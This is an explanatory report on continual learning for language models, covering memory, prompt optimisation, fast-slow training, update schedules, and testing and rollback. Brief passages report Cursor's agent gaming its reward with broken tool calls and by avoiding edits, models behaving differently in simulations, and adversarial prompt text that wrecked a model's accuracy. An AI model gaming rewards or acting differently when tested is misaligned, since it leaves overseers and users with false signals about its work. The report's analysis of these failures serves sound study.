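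Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily train a model to be racist, and enough well-meaning users might make it forget its original training. With frozen weights, a malicious prompt normally affects only one session. Giving each customer a separate adapter would limit the damage to that customer, but would also prevent the model from combining what it learns from different customers, which Patel considers one of the main benefits of continual learning.

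Lasting changes make testing harder as well. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model. If a model learns separately from each of a thousand customers, safety tests on the original version cover none of the thousand versions in use a month later. Fan, Liu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every model that has edited itself, which is practical for three edits but not for a system that changes with every conversation.

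## Changing the text around the model: prompts, memory and fast-slow training

A developer can avoid the risks of lasting weight changes by storing what a system learns as text. This text may be a document, a note from an earlier session, a procedure that worked before, or instructions that a program has tuned by trial and error. Software puts the relevant parts in the prompt, and the model learns from them in context. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists four advantages: people can read the text, changes take effect quickly, other systems can reuse it, and the model is immune to catastrophic forgetting because its weights stay the same. However, a system can still lose what it has stored as text.

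### One cycle of memory

Suppose the shoe shop's model promises free return postage to a customer in Norway, and a member of staff corrects it. A typical memory system handles the correction in four steps:

1. Before the session ends, the model condenses the correction into a note: "Customers in Norway pay for return postage."
2. The software saves the note outside the model, together with an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a separate network computes from the text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
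3. When another customer asks who pays to send boots back from Oslo, the software computes an embedding of the question and looks for the closest notes.
4. The software adds those notes to the prompt, and the model answers with unchanged weights.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by their lengths:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the question has the embedding (1, 2) and the postage note has (2, 3), their similarity is 8 / (√5 × √13) = 0.99. A note about shoe sizes with the embedding (3, −1) scores only 0.14, so the software leaves it out. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score indicates whether a note is about the right subject, but not whether it is correct or up to date.

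The same search works for documents that people wrote, such as the shop's returns manual, and for stored procedures, such as code that once solved a similar problem. Some systems let the model do the searching. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes memory tools that let a model create, read, update and delete files across conversations. It also covers ways to save space in the context window, such as pruning old material by fixed rules or having a program process the results from several tools and pass on only the final result.

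### One round of prompt optimisation

A note usually records one lesson. Prompt optimisation searches automatically for better instructions for a whole task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use a language model to read the record of failed attempts and rewrite the prompt. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only a simple one.
2. Run the system with this prompt on a few training tasks, and record its reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any error messages.
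3. Give the record and the prompt to a language model, the reflection model, which diagnoses the mistakes and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks, and discard it if the average score is no higher.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a number, such as 0 for a wrong refund decision. GEPA can also use an explanation, such as "the customer bought the shoes 32 days ago", which can suggest what to change in the prompt.

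The choice in step 1 has a large effect. Suppose prompt A gets the best score on three of four validation tasks and prompt B gets the best score on the fourth. GEPA then picks A with probability three quarters and B with probability one quarter, so it can still build on whatever B does well. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

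One of the prompts was for a system that searches for documents twice before it answers a question. The prompt began as a one-sentence request for a search query. The optimised version explains that the second search should find what the first one missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

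Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B. The average score was 45.2 with the original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one complete attempt and its score. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, mostly for validation. GRPO scored higher on problems from a mathematics competition, with 38.0 against GEPA's 32.0.

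### Playbooks that grow

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompt optimisers tend to favour short, general instructions and lose useful detail. It also describes a more sudden loss, which it calls context collapse, in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that had a model rewrite its whole memory after each task. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite, the memory contained 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no memory.

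Their own method, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate entries. Each entry contains a short strategy, fact or warning, with counts of how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. The same language model plays three roles: it attempts a task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries. An ordinary program merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. No step rewrites the whole playbook, so one bad update can't erase it.

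The researchers tested ACE with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other applications, and on two kinds of financial analysis. The table shows average scores on new tasks after each method had learned from a training set.

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA, with correct answers | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
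| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

ACE also needed 357 rollouts on AppWorld, compared with GEPA's 1,434.

The two groups draw different conclusions about prompt length. Agrawal and colleagues found that better optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts, but the long prompts in their comparison consisted mainly of worked examples. Detailed knowledge of many tools helps on AppWorld, so a long playbook is more useful there. Zhang and colleagues accept that a short instruction is often better for questions that require searching several documents, one of the tasks on which GEPA did well.

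### Training the weights and the prompts together

A better prompt can improve a model quickly, but long training of the weights may improve it more. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used the prompt optimizer GEPA to raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting the output of computer programs from 22.8% to 30.2%. Reinforcement learning with a fixed, simple prompt instead raised it to 41.4% after about 280,000 rollouts.

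Their method, fast-slow training, combines the two. They call the prompts "fast weights", although these are ordinary text and not parameters inside the network, and they call the model's actual weights "slow weights". Both serve one objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] over θ and Φ, with φ drawn evenly from Φ and y from p_θ(y | x, φ)

Here x is a task, y is the model's answer and r is the reward. θ stands for the weights, and Φ is a set of prompts from which each φ comes. Training alternates between the prompts and the weights:

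1. Take the training tasks for the next six weight updates.
2. Run GEPA on these tasks with the current model and the previous prompts, and keep the best four or eight prompts.
3. Hold the prompts fixed and make six reinforcement learning updates. The model answers each task eight times, with the answers divided equally among the prompts.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Suppose four prompts each produce two answers to a task, and both answers under one prompt are correct while the other six are wrong. If the program compares all eight answers, the model learns from the prompt that worked. If it compares answers only within each prompt, the model learns nothing, because the two answers under each prompt have the same reward. In an experiment with two prompts, comparing across prompts gave 40.7% on program outputs, versus 39.3% for comparing within them. The choice made little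 difference on another task.

The main experiments covered program outputs, mathematics, and HoVer-hard, in which the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.

| Task | Reduction in training steps to match reinforcement learning | Reduction in total rollouts | Estimated ceiling, reinforcement learning | Estimated ceiling, fast-slow training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
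| Program outputs | 3.0 times | 51% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 16% | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times | 51% | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The reduction in rollouts is smaller than the reduction in steps because GEPA also uses rollouts. The ceilings are rough estimates from curves fitted to the results. On HoVer-hard, the best saved model from reinforcement learning scored 19.7%, above the estimated ceiling for reinforcement learning.

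At the same reward, fast-slow training produced up to 70% lower KL divergence from the original model. Under the KL law of forgetting, lower divergence should go with less loss of earlier abilities. Mathematics was an exception, with about the same divergence under both methods. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to their starting model, which was worse at following instructions and so gained less from its prompts.

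More direct tests do not show greater robustness. On out-of-distribution tasks, models trained with fast-slow training but tested without the evolved prompts were about as accurate as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained models on three tasks in sequence, fast-slow training and every version of reinforcement learning retained about the same accuracy on the first task, between 44% and 46%.

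The clearest benefit of fast-slow training was that the model could still learn a new task afterwards. Tiwari and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and another with fast-slow training, then trained both on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first copy fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there for the rest of the 400-update test. The fast-slow copy learned almost as well as a model without the mathematics training. When the earlier subject was physics, the difference was much smaller, 24.2% against 19.9%. Lower KL divergence probably doesn't explain these differences, because the largest came after mathematics, where fast-slow training's divergence was no lower than reinforcement learning's.

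The three-task sequence switched tasks every 200 updates, from HoVer to program outputs and then to physics. Fast-slow training finished the second stage at 39.8%, while reinforcement learning never exceeded 21.1%. Adding a KL penalty or replaying old tasks didn't help reinforcement learning, but optimising the prompt once at each task change raised it to 34.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a suitable prompt for the new task. Unlike fast-slow training, however, this version needs a signal that the task has changed.

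Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, fast-slow training also relies on a separate frozen model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which GEPA uses to diagnose mistakes and write prompts. This help is not enough by itself, since optimising a prompt once with GEPA before reinforcement learning left the final accuracy on program outputs practically unchanged. But the experiments don't show how well the method would work if the 8-billion-parameter model had to write its own prompts. LANPO, a related method in which the model reflects on its own attempts, scored below ordinary reinforcement learning on both tasks where the researchers tried it.

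The weights and prompts also come to depend on each other. On program outputs, a fast-slow model scored 43.1% with its evolved prompt and 25.1% without it, while the reinforcement learning model scored 38.1% without an evolved prompt. A developer who uses this method has to keep the weights and prompt together.

### New games with fixed weights

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well a system adapts to unfamiliar situations while its weights stay fixed. The system plays turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

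score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs 20 actions where the human reference player needs 10 therefore gets 25% for that level.

The model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

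| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 percentage points at every setting. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

An experiment with an earlier model helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at that time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see many of its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions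 with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

The gap in Astra's scores is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can adapt far better when it keeps its working knowledge of a task. It doesn't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, because the Provider Adapter does both. It also doesn't establish that lessons carry over between games, because the Standard harness keeps notes only within a game. The preserved reasoning also lacks one of the usual advantages of stored text, because ARC Prize cannot read it.

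The higher score is also a poor basis for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize says its games have a narrow scope and fixed rules, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

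Some harnesses contain knowledge of the games. According to The Decoder, one hand-made harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's co-creator, distinguishes such tools from general settings that any customer can use, which he accepts. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, report 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their harness, against an official 30.16%, but theirs is not a verified ARC Prize result.

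The games may also be more familiar to the models than they seem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that ARC-AGI-3's format was public before Anthropic finished Opus 5, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. Nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Astra came out after Opus 5, so the same doubt applies to its score.

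### How stored lessons go wrong

A system can store a false lesson when it has no reliable way to tell success from failure. That lesson can then enter every later prompt on the subject and affect more customers than a single wrong answer would. In AppWorld, code that fails to run reveals a mistake, but labelling terms in financial documents provides no such signal. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers and let ACE update its playbook during the test, accuracy on the labelling task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

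Other lessons fit one case but are applied too broadly. One physics prompt from fast-slow training includes a rule that, when a question refers to a missing earlier problem, the model should not assume ideal conditions and should remember that air resistance calls for a higher launch angle. GEPA evidently derived this from a question about projectiles, but the prompt applies it to physics questions in general.

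Even harmless-looking text can disrupt a model. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompt additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail without contradicting its task. A prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of replacing it with a number.

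Lessons may also work best for the model that learned them. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 with prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit transferred, but the share varied by task. On one mathematics benchmark, the prompt optimised with Qwen3 8B added 1.1 points, while the one optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini added 5.9. Even different versions of one model can need different prompts. On HoVer-hard, a fast-slow model scored 21.2% with its own prompt and 17.9% with one that GEPA had optimised for the original model.

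The prompt grows as lessons accumulate. The fast-slow prompt for program outputs grew from four sentences to about a dozen paragraphs, with two separate rules about random numbers and several overlapping ones about the answer format. Long prompts cost more, and models may use them less well. Caching reduces the cost. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. The saving would be smaller for a playbook that changes after every task, because a cached prompt can be reused only up to the first change.

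Finally, a lesson can go out of date. If the shoe shop starts paying for returns from Norway, a search for notes on postage may retrieve both the old rule and the new one. Somebody has to delete or replace the old note. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts could remove outdated or incorrect entries from a playbook.

A prompt can also become stale because the model has changed. Tiwari and colleagues varied the number of weight updates between rounds of prompt optimisation from 6 to 48. With the longer interval, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% on program outputs and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard. But revising the prompt more often took a larger share of the rollouts, with GEPA using 41.6% of them at the shortest interval and 6.0% at the longest.

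## Matching the speed of adaptation to the speed of change

An AI system can take in new information within seconds from a prompt or over months of pretraining. Faster adaptation reduces the time the system spends giving outdated answers, but can also lead it to mistake an odd or incorrect observation for a change in the world. A model of a single changing number shows this trade-off exactly.

### Lag and noise

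Suppose a brand's shoes run slightly small, and the shoe shop wants to know by how much. The true figure, s, drifts as the factory replaces its equipment. At each step it changes by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of q. A customer then reports how the shoes fit, and the report y equals s plus random noise with a variance of r. The shop keeps an estimate m and moves it a fraction g of the way towards each report:

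m_t = m_(t−1) + g (y_t − m_(t−1))

Let d_t be the latest drift and n_t the noise in the latest report. The error of the estimate, e_t = m_t − s_t, is then

e_t = (1 − g)(e_(t−1) − d_t) + g n_t

The old error, the drift and the noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the error has settled, its variance V is the same before and after each step:

V = (1 − g)² (V + q) + g² r

Solving for V gives

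V = [(1 − g)² q + g² r] / [g(2 − g)]

The part with q is the error from lagging behind the drift, and the part with r is the error from following noise. After a sudden jump, a share (1 − g)^n of the jump remains in the estimate after n reports, on average. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the rounded results are:

| g | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total error | Reports needed to remove 90% of a jump |
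|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 230 |

The best g satisfies g²/(1 − g) = q/r, which gives about 0.095 here. When drift is slow compared with noise, the best g is close to √(q/r), so the variance of the drift has to quadruple before the best learning speed doubles.

The amount of data also matters. If 100 customers report at each step and the shop averages their reports, r falls to 0.01. The best g rises to 0.62, and the error falls from 0.095 to 0.006. A busy service can therefore learn faster than a small one, even if the world changes at the same pace for both.

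### How far this applies to language models

In a language model, g corresponds loosely to the learning rate, or to the share of new examples in the training data. Ku and colleagues varied stability and cue reliability during pretraining, which play the same roles as a low q and a low r.

But a language model stores many facts that change at different speeds. The capital of France has a q of practically zero, while a shop's prices may change every week, and a single update to shared weights affects both. The simple model also doesn't capture forgetting, because its estimate can always recover from a bad report.

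A prompt avoids part of the trade-off. If it contains the official returns policy, the noise is close to zero and the best g is close to 1, so the system should adopt the new policy at once. In-context learning can do this for one session without changing anything else. The formula is therefore useful for comparing places to store a change, but not for choosing a learning rate.

### Two learners at different speeds

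If the drift is steady and the noise is normally distributed, adding a second learner can't improve on one learner with the best g. A second learner helps when the pace of change varies.

Suppose the true figure stays constant for 500 reports at a time and then jumps by 5. The best single learner has g = 0.2 and an average squared error of 0.2. The shop could instead run a slow learner with g = 0.01 and a fast one with g = 0.5. It normally uses the slow estimate, but if the two estimates differ by more than 3, it uses the fast one for ten reports and then restarts the slow learner from the fast estimate. Noise alone almost never separates them that far, since 3 is more than five standard deviations of their usual difference. But two reports after a jump, the fast estimate has moved by 3.75 on average and the slow one by only 0.1. This rule reduces the average squared error to about 0.1.

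*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a similar design for predicting measurements of silicon wafers. A global model makes the main prediction, and two small adapters correct it for changes in the sensor readings and in the processing environment. A further correction switches on only when a shift exceeds a set threshold.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a related method in robotics, a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail and keeps refitting only its final stage, the readout, after deployment. In simulation, it ranked failures better than a frozen monitor on four of five test suites, although the 95% interval for the gain on the main suite reached zero. On all five, it did better than a monitor that resets after detecting a change. On recordings of real robots, it outperformed a full reset and retraining,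 but the paper treats that comparison as exploratory.

### How pretrained knowledge ages

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) studied how well language models predict text written after their training data ends. They trained one model on text from before October 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that included articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other articles from those two years, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 22 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely words.

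The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the newer model's on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap widened month by month. These percentages are hard to compare because the newer model's training data included different shares of text from the test period (6%, 15% and 35%, respectively).

Knowledge of names and numbers went out of date fastest. Predictions about politics and sport got worse more quickly than those about lifestyle, so q differs between subjects. Adding parameters did not solve the problem, and a model trained on recent data could outperform one that was 60% larger but trained on older data. The main model had only 287 million parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's models.

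### Updating compared with retraining

A developer can update an ageing model with new text or train a new one from scratch. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. The main models had 3 billion parameters. Each updated model trained first on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on an equal share of its remaining tokens in each of 113 monthly updates, about 3 billion per update in the longest runs. The researchers also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on text from all the months up to its cutoff.

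The best method combined replay of old text with a learning rate whose peak fell from month to month. It nearly matched the series of seven new models on general web text and produced an updated model every month. It used 440 billion tokens in total, while the new models used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many.

The amount of replay involves the same trade-off as g. Without replay, a model did well on the latest month but forgot much of what it had learned from pages a few years older. Using equal amounts of text from every month so far suits a fixed target, but by the end it gave the newest month less than 1% of the tokens, and the model did poorly on that month. Giving half of each month's tokens to new text and dividing the rest among all earlier months worked better. Methods that changed only the learning-rate schedule or added a penalty for moving away from the previous version did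 not prevent enough forgetting.

No single mix suited every subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, an established programming library, but it hurt performance on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. The simple model predicts this when different targets share one g. The study mainly measured how well models without instruction training predict text, so it gives less information about how a finished assistant would perform after 113 updates.

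### What to look up and what to train

Lazaridou and colleagues also examined 287 words that were new or suddenly common in 2018 and 2019, such as "Novichok". The table gives the perplexity on these words for a version of the model with fixed weights and for another that took a few gradient steps on the new articles as they arrived.

| Occurrence of the new word in an article | Fixed weights | Updated weights |
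|---|---|---|
| First | 695 | 357 |
| Second, with the first still in the context | 76 | 44 |
| Second, with the first no longer in the context | 2,719 | 1,430 |

Having the word in the context helped more than updating the weights, and combining the two helped most. The last row probably exaggerates the effect of losing the context, because it covers only articles long enough for the first mention to drop out. Perplexity in that row is far higher than for a first mention, which suggests that those words were harder to begin with. The large gain from context also comes partly from simple copying, which doesn't require understanding what the word means.

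Retrieval, or finding stored text and adding it to the prompt, can fill a gap in a model's knowledge if somebody has written the fact down, a search can find it, and the model already has the skill to use it. Prices, office-holders and returns policies usually meet these conditions. In the Synapse experiments described earlier, searching a database also gave exact figures more reliably than new weights did. This fits Tan's general principle for systems software that the decisions that drift fastest should go where they are easiest to revise.

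Other changes are hard to put in a document because they consist of thousands of small differences. Customers' slang, the look of photographs from a new phone and the habits of programmers who use a library may all change this way. A model can learn these changes by training on many examples. It may also need training for a new skill that it cannot perform even with good instructions, as with the transformers that failed on a rule outside their trained range despite plenty of examples in their prompts. The retrieval system may also need updating, because a search network that was not trained on a new term may fail to find the right document.

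### Update schedules in practice

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes update schedules ranging from occasional retraining on all the data to continuous learning from each new observation. The choice depends on cost as well as accuracy. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) uses "learning debt" for the gap between a frozen model and one that had learned from all the data so far. Katz argues that a developer should retrain when the expected loss from this debt exceeds the cost of an update.

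The drift model gives a simple version of this rule. With a random drift, the error variance of a frozen estimate grows by q at every step. Suppose the resulting losses grow by c dollars a day with each day since the last update, and an update costs C dollars. Updating every T days costs C/T + cT/2 a day on average, which is lowest at

T = √(2C/c)

If an update costs $1,000 and c is $20, the best interval is ten days. Losses have to grow four times as fast to justify updating twice as often.

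Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) found a similar interval by experiment in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*. They used five years of records from Merck, covering about 1,200 batches of one chemical product, and their model predicted the quality of each batch from measurements of the raw materials. During this time a supplier moved production to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches. Retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days, gave the best results under both sudden and gradual change. Searching again for the best model settings at each retraining added computation without improving the result. The study covers one quality measure and one type of model, a random forest of decision trees, which takes little computation to rebuild. Retraining a large language model from scratch that often would be far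 too expensive.

Some systems update more often. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast training jobs will run on different hardware. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of data (about 750,000 job attempts), and the most recent day is used for testing.

An alternative to a fixed schedule is to retrain when monitoring shows a need. A fair comparison allows the same number of updates under both approaches. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a learned rule for when to retrain performed better than a fixed schedule under this condition. In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026), a rule triggered by forecasting errors had no advantage over a fixed schedule when both made nine updates. The forecasting study tested when to replace the form of a model, not just its parameters, so the two results concern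 different decisions. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) combines both approaches, using software that checks each factory's models weekly and retrains them if accuracy has fallen, equipment has changed or enough new data have accumulated.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains language models from users' reactions within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing each version and collecting new data took 1.5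 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's programming agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

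Cursor updates its model every five hours mainly to keep training on-policy, not because programmers' needs change that quickly. After each update, the answers already collected come from an older version of the model. Feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch, and Cursor has enough users to collect one in that time. Each version's weights stay fixed while people use it, so this is rapid retraining rather than learning within a session.

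Jain writes that most other providers release a new model only every few months. Between releases, information about changes in the world has to reach their products through the prompt, a search tool or another form of stored text.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

A developer can test a fixed version for weeks before release, and the results still apply to the model that customers receive. If the model changes every five hours, it goes through about 34 versions during a week of testing, and the results apply only to the first.

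Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers a safety score by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Thirty-four updates that each lowered the score by 0.2 points would all be accepted, but together they would lower it by 6.8 points. A test of 1,000 questions would usually miss the individual losses, because a score of 80% on such a test has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor would reveal the total change sooner.

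Test results can go out of date even when the developer changes nothing. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies the same model of random drift to a company's AI agent. If the company stopped testing and made no further changes, then after about five weeks its uncertainty about the agent's performance would be as large as the largest effect it had seen from a single deployment. The five-week figure is rough, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. Uncertainty would grow faster for an agent whose supplier can replace the underlying model without changing its name.

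One weakness of testing before release is that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in the simulation, as the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Training on real use avoids this mismatch, but users then encounter mistakes that a simulation might have caught.

Fast learning is also risky when the reward is wrong. Cursor's training process originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Monitoring showed that it was making fewer edits, and Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose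 such tricks more readily than a simulation does. But this works only for faults that users notice, and code with a hidden security flaw may stay in a project and count as a success.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a general version of this problem in a model of evolution. An agent chooses between two actions, and its long-run growth is highest if it chooses the first with probability p, the chance that this action succeeds. If it uses probability f instead, the growth it loses is the KL divergence

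p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.8 but the system that evaluates the agent assumes 0.6, and the agent starts at f = 0.7. As the agent learns, f moves to 0.6. The measured loss falls from 0.023 to zero, while the true loss rises from 0.026 to 0.092. A more extensive search for improvements only gets the agent to the wrong target sooner. Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with the system's development.

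### Checks and rollback

Tan proposes three safeguards for systems in which an AI rewrites the software: a detector for when a revision is needed, a procedure for verifying each revision, and a verified fallback. Models that keep learning need much the same safeguards.

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) gives a procedure, with a case study in 3D printing. When the detector signals a change, the live model stays in place while the system collects 300 data points and fine-tunes a copy. The system then collects another 50 points and compares the two models' errors. The copy replaces the live model only if it passes a statistical test. The detector needs another 700 points to establish a baseline for the new model.

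Such checks add lag. Here, at least 350 data points pass before customers benefit from the update, and a second change could arrive before the detector is ready. Detection can also be slowed to reduce false alarms. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that raised an alarm only when three detectors agreed. This led to fewer false alarms, but the system took about ten minutes to report a large change after a software update. That delay may be acceptable for retraining a model, but it would be far too long for stopping a dangerous action.

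A system can also respond in stages. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) proposes that a mobile network first rescale the model's inputs, then fine-tune an adapter on recent data, then switch to another approved model, and finally fall back on fixed rules. Changes that take few resources and are easy to reverse come first. The researchers tested this only in an emulated network and left setting the alarm thresholds for a real network to later work.

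Rollback is simplest when every version stays in storage. In *Look Before You Launch*, each night's training produces a separate file that nobody can alter, and a pointer sets which file the software uses. The system keeps old versions for a limited time, during which an operator could return to one by moving the pointer.

Restoring old weights does not undo refunds already paid or code already published. The older model also knows less about recent changes, so a rollback replaces errors the newer model learned with errors caused by outdated knowledge. In fast-slow training, weights and prompts depend on each other, which suggests that the older model may not work with prompts or notes written for the newer one. A developer therefore has to save and test the weights, prompts and memory together, and have a human or a simple rule available for decisions that neither version can make safely.
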